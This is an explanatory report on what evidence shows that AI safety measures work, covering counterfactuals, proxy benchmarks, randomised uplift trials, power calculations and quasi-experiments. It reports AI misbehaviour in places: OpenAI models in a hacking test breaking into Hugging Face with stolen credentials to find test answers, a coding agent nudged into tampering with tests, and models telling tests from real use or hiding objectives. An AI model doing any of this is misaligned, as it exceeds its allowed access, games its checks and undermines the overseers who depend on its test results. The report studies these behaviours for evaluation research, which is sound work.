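# What evidence should count when judging AI safety measures

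## What has to be shown before we can say that an AI safety measure works?

An AI safety measure is anything people do to make harm from artificial intelligence (AI) less likely or less severe. The harm may be an everyday crime, such as fraud with a cloned voice, or an accident, such as an AI system damaging something its users relied on. It may also be a catastrophe of a kind that has not yet happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to design. Companies and governments have adopted many safety measures in the past few years, but it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and their effectiveness varies over time and between applications, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by an international group of experts.

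There are three kinds of safety measure. A technical safeguard is part of an AI system or the software around it. For example, when an AI agent carries out a long task with little supervision, a person or a second program may check certain steps, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, before the agent takes them. A developer practice is something a company does when it builds or releases its systems. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 only after a preview for "trusted partners", which left time to assess what the model could do. A public rule is imposed on developers from outside. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53,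 among the laws that require developers to share information about the risks of general-purpose AI. These categories overlap. OpenAI held its limited preview at the request of the US government, which made this company practice somewhat like a public rule.

### A claim about cause

A safety measure works if less harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. Evaluators call what would have happened without the measure the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If a company screened its model's conversations in March, for example, no record exists of what would have happened that month without screening. Every claim that a measure works therefore relies on a substitute for that record, such as data from a similar group that went without the measure.

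The same holds for checks on AI agents. Developers mostly judge agents by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score at the end. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) argues that a fixed test cannot reveal the value of stepping in halfway through a task, because that value depends on what the agent would have done without the intervention. It proposes inserting checks at random points in a modest number of runs and comparing what follows.

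Comparing harm before and after a safety measure is introduced can mislead, because it ignores what would have happened without the measure. Suppose that criminals use cloned voices to trick North Bank's telephone staff, and the bank installs software to detect them. Successful frauds rose from 200 in the year before to 260 in the year after, but voice-cloning tools were also getting cheaper. At South Bank, a similar bank with no detector, frauds rose from 150 to 300. If North Bank's frauds would also have doubled without the detector, it would have had 400, so the detector prevented 140, or 35 per cent. A before-and-after comparison would miss this and suggest that the detector was useless or harmful. When a risk is falling, the same comparison can make a useless measure look effective. If criminals had lost interest in voice cloning and frauds had halved everywhere, a detector that did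 nothing would have appeared to cut North Bank's frauds from 200 to 100.

The figure of 400 is an estimate that depends on the assumption that the two banks' figures would have moved together without the detector. Criminals who met the detector at North Bank may have started calling South Bank instead. In that case, the detector caused part of South Bank's rise, and 140 is too high.

A before-and-after comparison is sometimes enough to show that a measure works. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on evaluating public policy, allows one for a local measure with a single purpose, in a stable setting, where few or no other explanations could account for the change. Its example is a project that brings water to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, we can credit the project without comparing the village to another. AI safety measures are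 seldom introduced in such settings. Media reports of harmful incidents involving AI-generated content have increased substantially since 2021, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. A country that introduced a rule against such content in 2023 would probably have counted more incidents afterwards, even if the rule had helped. Some of the increase may also reflect journalists' growing interest in the subject rather than a rise in incidents.

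### From activity to harm averted

An evaluator with a sound comparison still has to decide what to compare. The UK government's *Magenta Book* tells evaluators to begin with a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how a measure should bring about its result, with the assumptions behind each step. For a safety measure, the steps run from activity to output to outcome to harm averted.

Suppose a developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The activity is the engineers' work on a filter. The output is a filter that runs on every conversation and blocks some answers. The outcome, if all goes well, is that fewer people with bad intentions get useful instructions, and the harm averted is the attacks that never happen or do less damage as a result. Any of these stages can fail to lead to the next. The company may leave the filter off one of its products.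 Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, as Bengio and colleagues note, and they can turn to models that anyone may download, whose safeguards are easier to remove. The people the filter stops might also never have managed the laboratory work, in which case blocking their requests prevented no attacks.

Announcements of progress tend to report outputs without showing that they had the intended effect. For example, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release carried by AAP. The release adds that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remains uncertain.

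The harm a safety measure prevents is hard to count, and for rare disasters there may be nothing to count. Evaluators therefore use a proxy outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm. The most common one for chatbots is the refusal rate, the share of a list of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. It stands in for how often real wrongdoers would get help, which in turn stands in for how much damage they would do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found such chains of proxies throughout. They found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate, and 68 per cent test a model on single exchanges, although real users go back and forth with it. They caution that these counts show tendencies and are not exact. Their central point, which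 does not depend on the counts, is that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, because nobody has established how the two are related.

A partial repair is to weight the test result by how often the situation arises in real use:

exposure per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of requests in each of two categories, one making up 1 in 1,000 real requests and the other 1 in 20. Exposure, the share of all real requests that are in the category and not refused, is 0.00005 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. Exposure is fifty times higher in the second category despite identical test scores, though it doesn't measure how much harm results.

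Yu and colleagues illustrate how to turn a benchmark failure rate into an estimate of yearly legal liability. They start from a benchmark on which OpenAI's older model GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 per cent of the time when users tried to extract copyrighted text. They multiply this by the share of queries that look like attempts to get round safeguards (about 1 per cent), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2 per cent), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is a liability of the order of $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the safety test. The 1 per cent is probably too high, since it covers attempts of every kind and not just those aimed at copyrighted text.

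Proxies are a more serious problem for some public rules. *Position* (2026), which discusses rules including SB 53 and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that behavioural tests cannot supply it however well testers run them. A model with a hidden objective might behave perfectly whenever someone is testing it. If that is right, a developer can pass every available test without answering the question that prompted the rule.

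### Four questions about one measure

The *Magenta Book* divides evaluations by the question they answer. An impact evaluation estimates what difference a measure made. The comparison of the two banks is a crude example. A process evaluation examines whether and how people carried the measure out, and what helped or hindered them. It might show that North Bank's staff switched the detector off at busy times because it raised too many false alarms. A value-for-money evaluation assesses whether the measure was a good use of resources, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing. The best-known method is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses costs and benefits in money, but the UK government also wants evaluators to weigh significant effects that have no price. At the bank, these might include the distress of honest customers whom the detector mistook for machines.

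These evaluations depend on one another. If frauds at North Bank had not fallen below the expected 400, the managers could not have learned from an impact evaluation whether the detector was poor or the staff had ignored it. They would have needed a process evaluation. A value-for-money evaluation generally needs an estimate of impact, since it is hard to compare a benefit of unknown size with a cost.

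People who judge AI safety measures also use a fourth kind of evidence: the views and experience of those who are affected by a measure, carry it out or pay for it. When gathered systematically, this is called stakeholder evidence. The *Magenta Book* lists recipients, front-line staff and the public among those whose needs an evaluation should serve, and treats recipients as having a view on what should be studied, but it does not make stakeholder evidence a separate type of evaluation. Bank customers can report that the detector humiliated them or that they feel safer with it, but they can't tell whether it reduced fraud. Some rating systems, such as GRADE in medicine and EMMIE in crime prevention, combine several kinds of evidence in one assessment.

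A companion document, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, covers AI tools in public services, such as a chatbot on a government website or a system that decides which patients get support first. It leaves out tests of models against technical benchmarks, but much of its advice also applies to AI safety measures. Evaluators should record conditions before the change, describe exactly what the comparison group received, name the AI model in use, and consider how public attitudes affect the result. They should also consider an experiment first, because whoever runs a digital tool can control who gets it and when. A developer can likewise switch a filter on for some users and not for others, but a law that binds every developer on the same day leaves no such comparison group.

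### Where a study can go wrong

The validity of a study is how far it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Internal validity is how far it supports the claim that the measure caused the observed difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats to validity that are specific to AI. One is that people in the group without AI quietly use it anyway. In an uplift trial, which measures how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task, this narrows the gap between the groups. If the task is a step towards a weapon, the AI will then look less dangerous than it is.

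External validity is how far a result holds for other people, systems, places and times. A study may be faultless in its own setting and still produce results that don't hold elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A safeguard that held in every test might therefore fail in real use if the model behaves differently there. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor.

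Construct validity is how far the measurements capture the thing they are meant to measure. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to look at records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a rule that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, outscored five of the models tested. The scoring helps to explain how that can happen. A common measure for such tasks, the F1 score, combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of unsafe cases found):

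F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the records are unsafe, a blind rule that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives it a respectable F1 score of 0.67. The rule can score this well without ever recognising a safe record because the F1 formula doesn't count correctly identified safe records.

A subtler failure occurs when one score mixes several things. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests. If the score reflected a single tendency to refuse, one underlying quantity should have been enough to predict which prompts each model would pass. Predictions were clearly better with three quantities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The prediction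 error was 0.258 with all three, against 0.322 with the best single quantity. The finding may not hold for other pools of models. Since 100 of the 398 prompts concern copyright, a developer could raise its model's "safety" score by blocking song lyrics without changing how the model answers questions about chemical weapons.

### Whether the risk is real, and whether the measure reduces it

People often offer evidence of a danger as though it were evidence for a remedy. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skill, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol went onto the internet without being told to. They used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI took up the case in September, according to the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way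 AI models are currently trained*. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together in a real system and not in a laboratory.

The break-in is strong evidence that the risk is real, but it provides very little evidence about what to do. Better isolation of the test computers, different training, or a monitor with the power to halt the run might have prevented it, and we can't tell from the incident alone which of these would have worked. The panel left open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

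A simple product keeps the two questions apart:

expected harm averted = expected harm without the measure × proportion by which the measure reduces it

Incidents, laboratory studies and forecasts can help us estimate how likely a disaster is, but to estimate how much a safety measure reduces that likelihood, we need some comparison with what would happen without it. The measure's benefit depends on both. Halving a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster lowers it by 0.0005, while cutting a 1-in-10 yearly chance of the same disaster by 1 per cent lowers it by 0.001, twice as much. So a filter with an excellent record may be guarding against a negligible risk, and a safeguard's failure is no reason to think the danger isn't real.

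The distinction also clarifies a common dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments. If they act early, they may adopt "ineffective or even harmful interventions", a concern mostly about whether measures work. If they wait, they may leave people exposed, which depends on whether the risk is real. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that regulation should first help people identify and study them. Such rules would supply evidence mainly for the first term of the product. A developer's disclosure of what its model can do may show that a safeguard is needed, but without a comparison it cannot show how much harm the safeguard prevents.

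## What can randomised trials show?

A randomised trial compares outcomes with and without a measure by letting chance decide who or what receives it. Suppose a chatbot company instead lets users choose whether to switch on a warning that appears when they seem to be falling for a scam. Careful people are more likely to switch it on. Say that, without the warning, 2 per cent of careful users and 4 per cent of careless ones would lose money to scammers in a year, and that the warning halves the risk for everybody. If all the careful users and none of the careless ones switch it on, 1 per cent of users with the warning will lose money, compared with 4 per cent of those without it. That three-point gap exaggerates the benefit, because the careful users would have lost money less often anyway.

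Suppose the company instead tosses a coin for each user to decide who sees the warning. If half its users are careful, about half of each group will be too, and losses will average 1.5 per cent with the warning and 3 per cent without it. The difference, 1.5 percentage points, is the true average effect.

Statisticians write Y(1) for how a person would fare with the measure and Y(0) for how the same person would fare without it. Nobody can observe both, so a trial cannot normally reveal the effect on any one person. It can estimate the average:

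average treatment effect = mean of Y(1) for everyone − mean of Y(0) for everyone

estimate = mean outcome in the group with the measure − mean outcome in the group without it

The estimate is fair because a coin toss is unrelated to how anyone would have fared. Both groups end up with roughly the same mix of careful and careless users, and they are also roughly alike in ways the company never thought to record.

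The shares are only roughly equal. In groups of ten, one group can easily get seven careful users and the other three. The imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, and significance tests and confidence intervals allow for what remains. Random assignment also balances only differences that exist before the toss. If frustrated people drop out of one group, or members of the control group get hold of the measure, the groups may no longer be comparable. An average can also hide opposite effects, since a measure that helps half of its users and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero.

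### What chance can assign

Researchers can use randomised trials to study much of AI safety. They can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, as in an uplift trial. A developer can randomly assign conversations to a new filter, or runs of an AI agent to human approval. Product features are even easier to test, because large software companies already routinely try them on random samples of users. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) discuss how organisations can learn more from such experiments. The group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

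A trial's result can depend on whether it randomises conversations or users. If a developer randomly applies a filter to some conversations, a user whose request is blocked can open a new conversation, which may be assigned to the unfiltered group. The filter will then look effective even though the user got the answer. Assigning each user to one group largely avoids this, unless users have several accounts.

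Randomised trials are of little use when there are few units to randomise. Suppose a government ordered three of six leading developers, chosen at random, to adopt a safeguard. There are 20 ways to choose three from six. Even if all three with the safeguard did better than all three without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, so the most lopsided outcome possible would barely reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The other three might also copy the safeguard or hire the people who built it, which would make its effect harder to detect. National laws are even harder to test this way, because a country can't be observed with and without a law at the same time.

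### Random checks on AI agents

An AI agent, by contrast, can be run many times cheaply. In the main experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene*, a customer-service agent handled account and order requests from simulated shoppers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as looking up a customer or cancelling an order, the software chose at random, with equal probability, whether to run the call immediately or send it to a second model for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the shopper for more information. The trial measured whether the agent completed the shopper's task correctly.

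A single run contains many of these coin tosses, so the method needs fewer runs. However, reviewing one call changes which later calls there are to review. The researchers therefore estimated the value of a review in two ways, once with later calls still reviewed at random and once with no later reviews. They also estimated the gain from a standing policy, such as reviewing every cancellation. Only the first estimate relies on the coin tosses alone, and the other two also need assumptions about how effects vary.

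With GPT-5 nano as the agent, review raised the success rate for both look-ups and changes to records. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect was close to zero across all look-ups but positive for look-ups of account details. To check their method, the researchers used 2,280 randomised runs with GPT-5 nano to predict the gain from each of nine review policies. They also tested each policy directly in 456 runs. Both methods gave gains for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the predicted range for eight.

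The same design can show at what point in a run an agent is most vulnerable. In another experiment, a coding agent worked on problems, some with tests that contradicted each other. After a failed attempt, it received at random either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to tamper with the tests. When the agent had one attempt left, the message encouraging tampering led to more rule-breaking than the neutral note did, by 9.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2.9 to 15.9. After the first failure, the difference was only 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1). A developer who can monitor only part of each run would therefore have some reason to monitor the end.

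Direct tests of a safety measure like this one are rare, but the results are preliminary. The agents were small models, tested on benchmarks that the best systems may find easy. In a third experiment, with a simulated phone, the researchers reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, two or three of the 49 would be expected to look significant by chance. The researchers recommend separate trials, with the comparisons fixed in advance, before anyone relies on a particular finding.

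### The Active Site trial

Trials with people are slower and far more expensive. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest one so far on whether AI helps beginners in a physical biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had an equipped laboratory, a stated goal for each task and 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody taught them the techniques.

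The team took steps to keep the groups comparable. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Firewalls blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops, and only four of its 76 members later reported using any. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. Twenty-five people left early or attended too rarely, and the main analysis counted them as failures so that drop-outs could not bias the comparison. The participants did know whether they had a chatbot, which no design could have prevented.

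The main measure, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was whether participants completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference and chance alone divided the nine successes between the groups, four or more would be in the AI group about 76 per cent of the time. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts.

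The AI group tended to do better on other measures. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain summary of the trial, describes a positive trend that falls short of significance. In the AI group 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55.3 per cent of the control group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner (P = 0.02). For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. The team also pooled the five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it concerns a typical single task, so it cannot replace the registered result.

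The difference in speed is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and so is one difference in success rates. Among people who attended regularly, 79.7 per cent of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). But attendance came after random assignment, so having a chatbot could have affected who kept attending. If it did, the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in ability or patience, and random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison.

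### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The data are too few to show whether the models helped novices. The completion rate was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each is approximately

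n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the sum is 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. The trial had 76 and 77. Run backwards, the formula gives groups of that size a power of about 28 per cent, so they would miss a real doubling roughly seven times in ten. Hong and colleagues, who used a one-sided test, put their power at about 36 per cent for a doubling of the odds.

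The researchers had planned the trial reasonably. They expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, and for rates like those, about 75 people per group gives 90 per cent power on a one-sided test. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot work had suggested. Rare outcomes need very large trials. When the success rate is small, the number of people needed per group to detect a doubling is about 23.5 divided by the rate. For an outcome that happens to 1 person in 10,000, that is about 235,000 people per group.

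Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a reassuring conclusion from an inconclusive trial. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and mentions a small sample and a significant outlier, but it still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small sample is a reason to doubt any conclusion, including a reassuring one. Every participant also had a model, so the trial could not show how much either model helps compared with having none. To establish that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would matter, and the whole confidence interval has to fall below that size. Reflection has since begun wet-lab trials, which take place at a laboratory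 bench, for more capable models.

The models of mid-2025 may also be a poor guide to those of late 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial to re-examine a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method. Of the 77 people in the AI group, the original coding had 56 choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage might have been 12 in 29 (41 per cent) rather than the 12 in 56 (21 per cent) implied by the original coding. The 41 per cent is an upper limit, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been the more able participants. Bad advice from the models was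 part of what held people back, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the Active Site laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-only biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Better models should narrow the gap between the computer and laboratory results if bad advice accounts for part of it, but they may not if it comes mostly from a lack of manual skill. Only another laboratory trial with current models could settle how much each contributes.

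### From the hazard to the safeguard

Participants in the Active Site trial used models with their safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, switched off. The trial therefore provides evidence about how much harm there would be without this safeguard, but almost no evidence about how much of that harm the safeguard prevents.

A direct test of the safeguard would add a third group, using the same models with the classifiers on, and compare it with the group that had them off. The trial would have to be very large, because a safeguard that removes part of a small effect is harder to study than the effect itself. Suppose AI without classifiers raises completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, and the classifiers undo half of that rise, bringing completion down to 9.9 per cent. Detecting the difference between 13.2 and 9.9 per cent at 80 per cent power would take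 about 1,470 people per group.

Amazon has come closer to testing a safeguard, with a task that is cheaper to run. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write hypothetical attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN). Some used an unreleased model and others used only ordinary internet search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It had to meet both criteria for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans that people first wrote without the model and then revised with it.

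Only the radiological domain met the standard. Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filter and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good way for a developer to use a trial, but the inference from it has two weak points. The participants who revised their plans did so on a second day, and no group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The drop below the threshold in the second round may also partly reflect a different set of participants. Randomly assigning people to the original or the modified model would have tested the effect of the changes. The outcome was also only an expert's opinion of the written plans, because nobody carried them out.

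### What it takes to run one

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote about running it in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, in the same range as leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Skilled staff were scarcer than money, especially people who can organise such an operation, four of whom worked on it full-time for more than a year. A trial with 320 people in each group would cost about $8 million at the same average cost per participant, but it should cost much less because most of the costs are fixed.

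Timing was a harder problem, because developers have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quick benchmark tests that developers run on each model are still reliable. METR's post limits this approach to releases that a company can partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a trial finds the model more dangerous than expected, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good classifiers take months to develop and real use helps reduce false alarms.

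Others who run uplift trials report much the same difficulties. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The median size of their studies was 110 participants, which suggests that low power is common. One interviewee noticed that a model began refusing far more requests partway through a project, although its name stayed the same. Active Site's participants instead gained new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. When everyone in the AI group gets a new model at once, the comparison between the groups stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing mixture of models.

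Paskov and colleagues also list remedies for control groups whose members secretly use AI, including locked-down laptops and an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. No such remedy exists when researchers want to know what terrorists could do, because they must study students and professionals instead, whose motives are different. They must also pick one route to the harm, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

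A trial estimates how well people use a current model now, but someone deciding whether to release it wants to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice. One interviewee complained that people confuse these two questions. Novices in the Active Site trial were still learning. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help practised users.

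### How strict should the standard be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 recommendations for making these trials more reliable, such as keeping the model version constant and registering the analysis in advance. It also provides a sentence for researchers to fill in, which exposes claims that go too far, such as "AI is safe" or "AI is dangerous", because they don't fit. For the Active Site trial, the completed sentence might be "Among 153 novices in one laboratory, assignment to mid-2025 AI models changed the rate of completing the core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

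The recommendation most open to dispute is that new causal claims about AI should meet a threshold of P < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because the field is young and false positives would set bad precedents. A stricter threshold means running larger trials or missing more effects. Under that threshold, detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 540 people per group instead of 320, and a trial as small as Active Site's would detect that doubling about 8 per cent of the time.

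Whether to use a stricter significance threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 320 people per group, a trial using the 0.05 threshold will miss a real doubling 20 per cent of the time and report an effect when there is none 5 per cent of the time. At 0.005, the figures are 50 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The stricter threshold raises the rate of missed effects by 30 percentage points and lowers the rate of false findings by 4.5. If a doubling and no effect are equally likely beforehand, this is worthwhile only if a false finding does more than about seven times as much harm as a missed effect. That is hard to believe for the claim that a model helps novices towards a weapon, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary restrictions, while a missed effect may leave a dangerous model without protection.

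When the claim is that a safeguard works, a false positive is the more harmful error, because a developer may then rely on a filter that does nothing, and perhaps release a more capable model as a result. A strict threshold is much easier to defend for such claims. The guidelines don't distinguish between the two kinds of claim, but they soften the rule by recommending that researchers report exact P values with effect sizes and grade evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. A P value of 0.03 for a dangerous capability would then count as suggestive evidence, and a developer could tighten its safeguards on that basis while a larger trial was under way.

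## What can be learned when nothing can be assigned at random?

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to pass a law, and companies often switch on a new safeguard for all their users at once. Researchers then have to look for a comparison that events have already created, and a study that uses one is called a quasi-experiment. Each of the four main designs replaces random assignment with an assumption about what would have happened without the measure, and the result is only as believable as that assumption.

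### Projecting a trend

An interrupted time series needs many measurements from before a measure began and many from after. The researcher fits a line to the earlier ones, extends it past the starting date and compares it with what happened:

outcome in month t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here T is the month the measure began, and D is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. b is the old trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. Suppose a chatbot company receives 100 scam reports in January and ten more each month, reaching 150 in June. It introduces a warning in July. If the old trend had continued, there would have been 160 reports that month. If 130 arrive, the warning has apparently prevented 30, even though 130 is above the average of the previous six months.

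This works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else affected it in July. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) deals with a version of this problem. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so there was no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The researchers instead compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change, and used the same dates in 2022 as a check. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point in 2022.

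The check rules out a seasonal dip in mood, but not other events of February 2023. Upset people also post more (daily posts quadrupled), so the share of negative posts doesn't measure the share of unhappy users. The researchers concede that the design cannot establish causation. Their best evidence comes from reading the posts. Of 100 that a classifier had labelled as sad, 60 blamed changes to Replika. These findings concern a side effect of the measure, and the study did not examine whether minors were safer.

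### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group with the measure. The two banks from the start of this report supply the four numbers it needs:

| Successful frauds | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank (detector) | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| South Bank (no detector) | 150 | 300 | +150 |

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before) = 60 − 150 = −90

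By this calculation the detector prevented 90 frauds, but the earlier estimate from the same figures was 140. The earlier estimate assumed that, without the detector, frauds at both banks would have grown by the same percentage, while this one assumes they would have grown by the same number, which is the usual form of the "parallel trends" assumption. Four figures are not enough to tell which assumption is right. Data from several earlier years would help by showing whether frauds at the two banks had been changing by the same number, the same percentage, or neither.

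Google has applied the design to a real safeguard. Its search engine displays a message above the results when its classifiers detect a search for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025, in eleven regions, the company replaced a message about reporting such material with one about the consequences of seeking it and where to find help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared search logs from those regions with logs from comparison countries. The new message reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old message. The study did not compare it with showing no message, and some people may have continued on another site. Twelve days later, Google introduced a milder rewording in ten more countries, but the team could not study its effect because it had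 no suitable comparison group.

A company can create a comparison by releasing a feature in some countries first. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) first checked that petitions in the four countries had followed parallel trends before the tool arrived, then found that access made the median petition 49 per cent longer but no more likely to attract a comment. An AI developer could release a safety filter in the same way.

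Italy created a comparison without meaning to when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using the public record of their work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In simplified form, their model was:

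outcome for user i on day t = αᵢ + λₜ + β × (1 if the ban applied to i on day t, otherwise 0) + error

The term αᵢ accounts for whatever is constant about a user, λₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone that day, and β is the effect of the ban. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half its usual level, on the first two working days. The effect then faded. Three other measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did users without a listed organisation.

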